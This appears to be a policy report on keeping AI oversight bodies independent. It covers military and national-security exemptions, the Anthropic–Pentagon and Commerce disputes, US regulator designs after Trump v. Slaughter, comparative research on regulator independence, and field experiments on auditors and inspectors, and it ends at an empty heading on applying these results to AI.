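A director whom nobody can dismiss may still have no right to inspect the system in question. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them. Under recital 24, a system with both military and civilian purposes remains within the Act, so the company in the earlier drone-footage example could not use its defence contract to exempt the version that monitors traffic. But the ministry's version would be exempt if it had no other purpose, so a company that wanted less scrutiny could keep the two versions separate.

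The EU had limited room to go further, because its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes read national security exemptions narrowly. In *Privacy International* (2020), it applied EU privacy law to a British requirement that telecoms companies hand data to the intelligence agencies, because the companies themselves were processing the data. The AI Act's exemption applies regardless of who carries out the activity, which seems to rule out the same argument for AI contractors.

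The Council of Europe's convention lets governments exempt national security activities on the understanding that they still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. However, the duty to have an independent oversight mechanism does not cover exempted activities, so each government judges for itself whether it has met this condition. The exemption for national defence has no conditions.

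American rules for federal agencies' use of AI depend on the type of system. In April 2025 the White House budget office required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and keep humans in charge of it. These rules do not cover AI that is part of a "national security system". The statutory definition includes systems used for intelligence, national security cryptography, commanding forces or operating weapons, and other systems critical to a military or intelligence mission. Payroll, logistics and other routine administration do not count as critical. In practice the agency that runs a system first decides its category, and an outsider can challenge a mistake only after learning that the system exists.

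### Accountability in the chain of command

For these exempt systems, the US government relies mainly on its own commanders and agency heads. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing a Biden administration memorandum. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, commanders and agency heads are responsible for how their people use AI. They answer up the chain of command to the president, who answers to the voters. In the fact sheet, the White House also promises that the agencies will never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans. The agencies must adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers and make sure their systems are robust and controllable.

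The memorandum also aims to prevent anyone, "commercial or otherwise", from disabling or altering a system that soldiers depend on without prior approval. A supplier could otherwise switch off an army's software during an operation. Nguyen and Horowitz explain the reasoning in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, writes that the government depends on a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. It therefore uses contracts to get the control that ownership would give it.

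Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits, and notes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans in the chain of command to be responsible for military AI. This makes it easier to find the person responsible after a failure. But the commanders may be judging systems they asked for and need to succeed, and they are not independent of the president, who wants faster adoption. Horowitz warns that the arrangement works only if those enforcing it respect checks and balances. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

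Testing has also moved closer to the agencies that use the systems. According to Nguyen, the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards institute for voluntary tests, while the new policy builds up testing within the national-security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. This could produce stricter tests, since a supplier that wants the contract cannot refuse them, but it also lets the agency that wants a system decide whether it has passed. Nguyen proposes that Congress write the main safeguards into law and pay for independent evaluation.

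The rule about prior approval could also obstruct a civilian regulator. If a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a model that the armed forces also use, the company's contract might forbid it to disable the military copy without the Pentagon's approval. A presidential memorandum cannot override a statute, so Congress could settle the conflict in advance by stating which obligation comes first. Otherwise, the company and the Pentagon could readily argue against disabling the military copy.

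Suppliers that set their own limits may lose business. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Nguyen and Horowitz's article connects this rule to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

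### Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to foreign entities. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, according to *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026).

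The government argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier able to change its model could interfere with operations. Neither argument is frivolous. Both would justify buying from someone else, which the Pentagon did, but they are weaker grounds for a ban on Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, because the government used two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), says the appeals court accepted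 that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

The second dispute was about the release of new models. In mid-June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. In practice, this forced Anthropic to suspend access for everyone. The government had reason to worry that the models would help people carry out cyberattacks. But according to Anthropic, the order did not explain the concern in any detail, even though the company had briefed officials during a limited release over the previous two months. A large group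 of cybersecurity experts objected that the order had damaged defenders' work without a convincing reason.

The interruption was temporary. At least one foreign organisation had access to Mythos 5 by July, when the UK AI Security Institute tested it, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic announced successors to both models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

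The June directive worked as a stop order, although no AI oversight body issued it. It is good evidence that a government can quickly halt a frontier company's product if it wants to. But the government published no standard and gave no full explanation, and nobody independently checked its claim. Wilf-Townsend adds that the government's measures seemed to focus on one company even though its competitors may have been in a similar position. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are treated differently because their risks differ.

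These disputes also affect how willingly companies will cooperate with an oversight body. A developer that depends on federal contracts and export permission has a motive to stay quiet about a ministry's misuse of its model. An access power that obliges the company to hand over records would help, because the company could then say it had no choice.

### Designs that remain in the United States

If Congress creates an AI regulator whose heads the president can dismiss at will, it can still try to restrain the president by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and votes that need more than a simple majority. On a commission with members from both parties, a vote of that last kind would require support from the minority.

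These rules can only stop a regulator from acting. Suppose a commission has five seats and needs four votes for a stop order. A president who dismisses two members makes stop orders impossible, which may be what the company or ministry wanted. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) advises businesses to consider the delays that could follow if dismissals leave agencies with too few members to decide.

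Protecting the staff from dismissal might do more. The Supreme Court has not decided whether its new rule extends to lower-ranking officers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that older rulings let Congress protect some of them. Just Security proposes to limit posts without job protection to 1% of the government's workforce, and to require the approval of Congress before an agency lays off 50 or more people. The layoff threshold is too high for a small technical body, because an AI testing unit with 49 employees could lose all of them without that approval. Protected staff can find and record a problem, but they still need the head to sign an order.

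An office of Congress would be more independent of the president. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. One existing model is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The president cannot unilaterally dismiss its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a 15-year term.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give an official it can remove the power to execute a law. The Court struck down the power Congress had given the Comptroller General to determine spending cuts that the president had to carry out. An AI office in Congress could therefore test models, question officials and publish its findings, but it could not fine a company or stop a system.

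An oversight office within Congress might struggle to get evidence from the executive. If an official defies a subpoena from Congress, the prosecutors who would bring criminal charges work for the president. The Comptroller General can sue agencies for their records, but not where the president has designated the activity as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress has more leverage through its control of funds, and could refuse to pay for a military AI system until its office had seen the test results.

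Even an office within the legislature may have to defend its independence. President Trump tried to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court has let her stay during the lawsuit, according to the Congressional Research Service, but has not ruled on the merits. The president can argue for control of the Copyright Office because it also writes regulations. He would have a weaker argument for controlling an AI office that only investigated for Congress.

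Congress might instead create a separate body that only investigates and reports. The majority in *Slaughter* distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress, but it did not say which existing bodies qualify. Sotomayor's list of agencies likely to come under presidential control includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and cannot fine anyone. The president has also dismissed members of the US privacy board, which can only review and advise. A new body would have the best chance of protecting its members from dismissal if its statute required it to report to Congress and gave it no power over private parties beyond gathering evidence. It would then be an evaluation institute, and another body would have to act on its findings.

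States have more freedom, because the president's power of dismissal covers only federal officials. If its constitution allows, a state could create an AI regulator that can issue fines and stop orders and whose head is protected from dismissal. In most states the voters elect the attorney general, so the governor cannot simply replace the official who sues companies. A large state's rules may also affect other states if a company prefers to run one testing programme for the whole country.

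But a state regulator cannot oversee the Pentagon. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a case about a state tax on the Second Bank of the United States, the Supreme Court established that states may not obstruct the lawful operations of the federal government. Congress can also override state laws that regulate companies. State agencies might therefore solve the problem of dismissal only for civilian AI, and only while Congress lets them continue.

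The last design relies on private auditors. Wilf-Townsend argues that *Slaughter* strengthens the case for them. Even before the ruling, supporters argued that private organisations could pay technical specialists more than the civil service does, and could respond to new risks faster than an agency that takes years to write a rule. Private auditors may now also be better protected from the president. The government would award them licences or contracts for several years and review these periodically, rather than direct their daily work. If the law required a formal process to end a contract, the president could not dismiss an auditor simply by sending a letter.

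Wilf-Townsend also expects auditors to make the government's claims easier to check. In the June dispute, the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and a rebuttal from a company with an interest in the outcome. An auditor that had already tested the model could have offered a third opinion. Auditors would also help people who want stricter regulation, since a president may favour a national champion as easily as punish a company. Illinois and Connecticut have already passed laws that give outside auditors a role.

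The main objection is that auditors may serve whoever pays them. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that auditors in Gujarat, India, underreported pollution when the factories chose and paid them, and that credit rating agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. A weak auditor's approval could make a developer look safer than it is. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would reduce this problem, but companies will also lobby over the system's design. The Supreme Court may also revive an old doctrine that limits how much public authority Congress can give private organisations, so Wilf-Townsend wants a federal agency to keep the final say. That would again leave the decision to an official whom the president can dismiss.

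Private auditors may be no safer from retaliation than Anthropic was, since a government that can cut a developer off from military contractors could do the same to an auditing firm with other clients to lose. Wilf-Townsend also leaves national-security reviews to the executive, so the auditors would mostly see civilian models. To examine a military system, they would need security clearances from the government that uses it.

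## Comparisons across countries: independence in law and in practice

American regulators relied for ninety years on a protection that the Supreme Court has now removed. To find out how well such protections work while they last, political scientists score the laws that govern regulators in many countries and compare the scores with what happened to the people in charge. Nearly all of this evidence comes from central banks and from regulators of markets, utilities, food or the environment, because AI bodies are too new.

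### Scoring the law

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in seventeen Western European countries, using questionnaires about the rules in their statutes. The index has five equally weighted parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1.

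| Question | Scores 0 | Scores in between | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the head's term? | no fixed term | 5 years (0.6) | over 8 years |
| Who appoints the head? | one or two ministers | parliament (0.5) | the agency's own board |
| Can the head be dismissed? | whenever the appointer likes | only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67) | never |
| Where does the budget come from? | the government | government and industry fees (0.5) | industry fees |
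| Who holds the regulatory powers? | others, and the agency only advises | the agency and the government (0.25) | the agency alone |

The average score was 0.41 and the highest 0.83. About a fifth of the regulators scored zero because a ministry did the job itself.

Protection from removal carries little weight in this index. It is one of six questions about the head and one of six about the board. If the questions within each part count equally, a law that lets a minister dismiss the head and board members at will scores less than 0.05 points below one that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy. Yet a minister with that power can make a long term of office meaningless. The index also gives full marks for a budget that comes from industry fees, because it measures only independence from politicians. An AI body funded entirely by fees from three or four frontier developers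 would get the top score on that question.

Hanretty and Koop (2011), in *Measuring Regulators' Statutory Independence*, tried to avoid choosing the weights by hand. They used data from 175 agencies worldwide to estimate how well each provision distinguishes the more independent statutes from the less independent ones. A ban on holding other public offices was very informative, while the source of funding was hardly informative at all. They dropped the question of who appoints the head because the answers did not fit the pattern of the rest. However, a provision that indicates a strong law may not itself protect anyone.

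Gilardi found that telecoms and electricity regulators had about twice as much formal independence as those responsible for medicines, food safety and the environment. The proposed explanation is that investors want assurance before they invest in a network that the rules will not change afterwards, and an independent regulator provides it. An AI oversight body that exists to protect the public looks more like a food safety agency, so its founders may feel less pressure to make it independent.

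### Measuring what happens in practice

Counting the decisions a regulator makes against the government's wishes would be the most direct measure of its actual independence. But outsiders often don't know what the government wanted, and a regulator may agree with a minister for good reasons. Researchers therefore look for signs that are easier to observe.

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) collected data on the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 Western European agencies. For each agency, they calculated how quickly its heads turned over and what share of changes of government were followed by a new head within six months. That share averaged 9% across the agencies. They combined the two figures into one score.

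The blatant cases behind these numbers include Greece, where the new government replaced the entire board of the financial markets regulator after the election of March 2004. More often, governments wait for a term to end and do not renew it. Portugal's government declined to reappoint the chairman of the competition authority, Abel Mateus, after he clashed with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities. Protection against removal does not help in such a case, but a long, non-renewable term would.

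An obedient head can also stay in office for decades, and this method would count that as independence. Hanretty and Koop looked for obedient heads among the 26 who had served at least twelve years, and found little sign of them. One of the 26, Valfrid Paulsson of the Swedish environmental agency, had successfully opposed his government's plan to dam a river.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, used a broader set of signs of independence in practice, which Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) list in *The independence of regulatory authorities*. They include how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency meets with politicians or industry, who influences its budget and whether appointments are partisan. Maggetti scores independence from politicians and from the regulated companies separately, and an AI body would need both. Assessing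 each agency this way takes a lot of work, and the comparison with formal independence covers only 16 regulators.

### Does a stronger law help?

Hanretty and Koop found that independence in law moderately increases independence in practice. The table gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each factor, using the simpler of their two models. For the rule of law, one standard deviation is about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom. Veto players are the parties, chambers or other actors whose agreement a political decision needs.

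| One standard deviation more of | Change in the independence score (standard deviation 0.82) | Change in the share of new governments soon followed by a new agency head (average 9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | +0.23 | −4 percentage points |
| Rule of law | +0.49 | −7 percentage points |
| Veto players | +0.28 | −5 percentage points |

The rule of law matters most, probably because governments that obey judges are also used to leaving other independent officials alone. Veto players, such as a coalition partner or a second chamber, help only where the law requires the government to get their agreement before it punishes a regulator.

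Hanretty and Koop use the Greek financial regulator to show the limits of statutory reform. To become more independent in practice than its German counterpart, BaFin, it would need the third-strongest statute in the sample, and Greece would also have to become as law-abiding as Norway. Still, a parliament can rewrite a statute in one session, whereas nobody knows how to increase a country's respect for the law that quickly.

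The result is less solid than the table suggests. Without adjustment for other factors, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, almost zero. When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government, instead of six, the effect of formal independence just missed even the loosest standard threshold for statistical significance.

Veto players may explain part of the missing correlation. Gilardi found that countries with many of them give their regulators less formal independence, perhaps because policy there is already hard to change. If the same countries also interfere less in practice, weak laws will often coincide with independent regulators, hiding any benefit of a strong law. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the case for legal protection depend on adjusting for the right variables.

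In Maggetti's smaller sample the link was weak too. On scales from 0 to 1, a one-point increase in formal independence was associated with a 0.37-point increase in independence from politicians in practice, with a standard error of 0.43. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. BaFin and the Swedish competition authority were more independent than their laws suggested, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had little independence despite strong laws. These cases show that the law alone does not determine how independent a regulator is. But with only 16 regulators, the average is too imprecise to show that the law is useless. The data are compatible with anything from a slightly harmful effect to a very large beneficial one.

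Maggetti also found that older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, and that those active in European networks of regulators were more independent of the companies they regulated. Hanretty and Koop found no effect of age, though they warn that they can't test this properly with their data. If Maggetti is right, an AI body is most vulnerable to politicians in its first years, when it also has to set precedents. It could join an international network from the start, since colleagues abroad are a source of expertise and allies.

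None of these studies can prove that the law itself made regulators independent in practice. Countries whose politicians respect regulators may also write better laws for them, in which case copying those laws elsewhere would achieve little. Hanretty and Koop adjust for this with a general index of the rule of law, but the index cannot capture everything about how politicians treat officials.

Independence also does not guarantee good regulation. Gilardi and Maggetti point to Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice, had more than 2,500 staff and important powers, and still failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

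### Evidence from central banks

Central banks allow a better test, because economists can compare independence with inflation. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the laws of central banks in up to 72 countries over four decades. They also measured how often the governor changed and surveyed specialists in 23 countries about actual practice. In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no visible relationship with inflation, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. Cukierman and colleagues infer that practice departs further from the law in developing countries.

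Later work has weakened even this result. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports a re-analysis using the original data for the 1980s and a newer measure. It found a weak link or none between independence and inflation, whether researchers measured independence by the law or by the turnover of central bank governors.

Governors can also lose their jobs because inflation is high, so turnover may be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) address this in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* by following countries over time and allowing for economic trends before each change of governor. They studied 132 changes at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. Each of them independently read the news coverage of the doubtful cases to judge whether politics had driven the departure or the new appointment. Interest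 rates fell and inflation rose after the announcement of a politically motivated change.

People expected long-term inflation about 1 percentage point above the official target where most changes of governor were political, and more than 2 points above it where such changes were the norm. Bolhuis and colleagues found no such pattern for the legal indices. A score for the statute is therefore a poor guide to whether a government has already got round it, though the law may still prevent some political dismissals.

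The method did not count departures over a personal scandal as political. This weakness matters for any overseer, because a government that wants to remove somebody can look for a scandal.

Economic growth also picked up after political changes of governor, at least for a while, so a government that replaces its central banker gets the benefit early and the harm later. The same could happen with an AI oversight body. If a minister replaced a strict director, companies could release their models sooner, and any harm might come after the next election. But AI oversight has no equivalent of the monthly price figures that show when a central bank is failing, so a pliant successor would be harder to detect.

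### AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

For AI itself, the available comparisons cover rules rather than behaviour. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Australia, Brazil, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

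Schwab and colleagues left out the United States and China because they wanted to know how governments deal with powerful models built elsewhere. They included only jurisdictions where no locally based developer had trained a model above the computing threshold in California's frontier AI law. France and Canada have well-known developers, Mistral and Cohere, but both companies fall below that threshold. From the eligible jurisdictions, the researchers selected a range of regions and languages they could read. The sample is therefore not representative even of countries without a frontier developer, and it excludes the two governments with the most direct power over frontier companies.

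Five researchers searched official texts up to 30 July 2026 for four kinds of rule: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and the means of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. They used AI tools for much of the extraction, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. They also recorded cases where a complete search found nothing.

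One study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are binding law in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. The UK has twelve, but they are in statutes on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Testing has the widest gap between how many provisions exist and how many are binding. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law. Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party.

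The bodies that test AI models are in a similar position. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or something like it, but only one of these bodies, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing these models, and 48% of them can enforce rules. Most of the 144 are ministries, financial supervisors and other authorities that existed long before the models did. Of the 31 designed specially for AI, four have enforcement powers, and one of those, in Kenya, has only been proposed in a bill. An institute that discovers a dangerous model may therefore depend on an authority that has no power over the developer.

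Schwab and colleagues produced these figures by counting one provision for each section of a text, so a long guideline can produce more entries than a short statute with heavy fines. They also built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look thorough. The share of binding provisions can understate the pressure on companies. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but an expert there told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk losing its licence.

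The mapping covers only civilian oversight. It leaves out defence and national security because governments often don't publish their rules in those areas, and researchers can't tell a secret rule from one that doesn't exist.

Prabhakar and colleagues include the United States and China in their comparison of eight jurisdictions, but they also assess only what policies provide on paper. No dataset yet measures the actual independence of AI bodies, and the methods used for older regulators will not produce one soon. At the average agency Hanretty and Koop studied, 91% of changes of government passed without a new head in the following six months, so if the director of an AI institute keeps the job after one election, researchers will learn almost nothing about whether the institute is independent.

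## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Unlike comparisons between countries, field experiments can isolate the effect of a change in oversight. Researchers randomly divide factories, villages or towns into two groups, then change the inspections or audits for only one. If the groups then behave differently, the change is probably the reason.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting factories. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could lose that certificate for filing a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

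Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the work at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and reviewed them only as a formality.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. A lottery put 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under the new system. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per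 audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also rechecked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. The table shows readings for particulates, an air pollutant, that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Rechecks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

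Auditors hired by the factories reported 7% of particulate readings above the limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, compared with 56% in the rechecks. The new system reduced this 29-percentage-point gap by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when the researchers had assigned it to the factory than when the factory had hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

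About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. Water pollutants fell by 0.30 standard deviations on average. For a common measure of organic waste, that would be a drop of about 60 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the limit was 30, so a factory could become much cleaner and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping their readings lowers the overall estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

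The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator cut off a factory's electricity or threatened to close it in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found pollution below 1.5 times the limit.

The treated factories got random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected some not to work on their own. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but never rechecked could take the money and still invent readings. If rechecks were the only change, factories could still look for an auditor known to be lenient.

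Only the bonus for accuracy started later, and reported pollution at the treated factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when it did. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, unless something else changed at the same time. A government that copied only the central fund would be relying on a measure the trial did not test by itself.

A permanent scheme would also need a source of money, since the researchers raised the fund themselves. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. About 30% of factories in each group filed no audit in a typical year, even though the regulator could close them for it. The experiment's two years may have been too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding.

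### Choosing where to inspect

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate at the treated factories and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits to factories the regulator chose. When the regulator chose, it inspected half of the factories less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times.

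The researchers fitted a mathematical model to the trial's data and estimated that the regulator's targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and could have targeted its inspections better with better information.

Under the deterrence model, regulators should raise the chance of detection, but extra visits do little for that if inspectors go where there is little to find. An AI oversight body would have to choose which models and safeguards to examine, and it would need incident reports or tips from employees to choose well. But inspectors who can choose their targets can also avoid some, and a minister who cannot dismiss the director might still suggest sending staff elsewhere. Choosing some inspections at random would make it harder to avoid particular targets, though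 it would also make inspections somewhat less efficient.

Random inspections can also work well by themselves. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied California's workplace safety agency, which randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. The agency had already narrowed the search to dangerous industries, which may be why random visits achieved more than they did in Gujarat. The study is good evidence that inspections need not harm business, but a safety visit disrupts a company far less than a stop order that delays a new AI model for months.

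### Village roads in Indonesia

Fines have little effect on public officials, so experiments on corruption are a closer match for overseeing ministries. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants of about $8,800 each. The national audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken's team told 283 of the villages that the agency would certainly audit them.

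To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors also collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared the resulting cost with the village's accounts. About 28% of reported road spending was missing in villages with the usual chance of an audit, and making an audit certain reduced this by about 8 percentage points. In one version of the analysis, the reduction was 5 points and not statistically significant. Villages that auditors visited during construction had no less spending missing than those they visited only afterwards, so the reduction probably came from the threat of an audit.

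Even when an audit was certain, about a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural, such as a badly kept ledger or missing receipts, and would not have proved theft in court. Village officials were rarely prosecuted anyway. But the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, so an official risked disgrace and losing the next election. Olken estimated that where the village head faced an election within two years, the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

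Officials may also have switched to a form of favouritism that the auditors did not check. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with an average of 30% for all households. Olken leans towards favouritism over the explanation that officials who feared an audit wanted workers they could trust, because they did not also turn to other people with many social ties, and officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs. An AI company that knows which tests an auditor will run could similarly neglect the risks that the tests leave out.

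Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither measure clearly reduced total missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Few people had a similar personal reason to check how much gravel was delivered. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders tended to give them to their own supporters.

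Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, later reanalysed the experiment and found that these measures greatly reduced missing spending in villages that expected no audit but had no effect in villages that expected one. They argue that a credible audit discourages citizens from monitoring officials. If so, an AI oversight body should not assume that complaints from the public will simply add to its own inspections, because employees and customers who might have reported a problem may leave the job to the inspectors.

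### Brazil's audit lottery

In Brazil, audits had a greater effect through the courts than through elections. Since 2003, the federal Comptroller-General's office has chosen which municipalities to audit by public lottery. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to check how it has spent federal money. They examine randomly selected projects and cannot add others. The office publishes the report and sends it to prosecutors, the police, the courts and the local legislature. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once.

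Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns in their second or later audit with towns in their first. Corruption was about 8% lower in the towns that had been audited before. An audit also made a later police operation or conviction 20% more likely. The researchers tested whether mayors had simply learned to hide corruption better and found no support for that explanation.

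The effect spread to other towns through the news. In municipalities with local media, having one more neighbour audited reduced corruption by 7.5%. In 2010 police arrested the mayor of Satubinha after auditors found that he had diverted money from 23 contracts. According to a political activist's blog, the mayor of a neighbouring town left in a small plane when the radio announced the arrest, afraid of being arrested next.

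Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption. This estimate is less certain than the 8% and 20% figures because it depends on a model of what mayors want and what they believe about future audits. Elections also mattered, though less. Earlier research on the same programme found that voters punished corrupt mayors and rewarded honest ones if an audit came out before the election.

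Whether mayors can predict an audit also seems to matter. In Puerto Rico, audit reports that came out just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect later disappeared. Avis and colleagues note that Brazilian mayors cannot anticipate an audit, because a lottery decides which municipalities are audited. They also describe an experiment in which the Comptroller-General's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This reduced the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. The mayors knew the odds of an audit but not which municipalities would be chosen, much as Avenhaus recommends for inspections.

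A random draw cannot protect the programme's budget. The office held as many as seven lotteries in some years and only one in others, partly because federal budgets fluctuated. A government that could reduce the number of lotteries could get fewer audits without interfering with the draw.

The audits also seem to have had less effect on officials below the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found that these officials improved in the short run only in their managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising, since Brazilian law allows severe penalties for corrupt officials. For an AI oversight body, the equivalent officials are those who run a ministry's systems and keep the test records, and putting pressure on the minister may not change what they do.

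### Applying the results to AI

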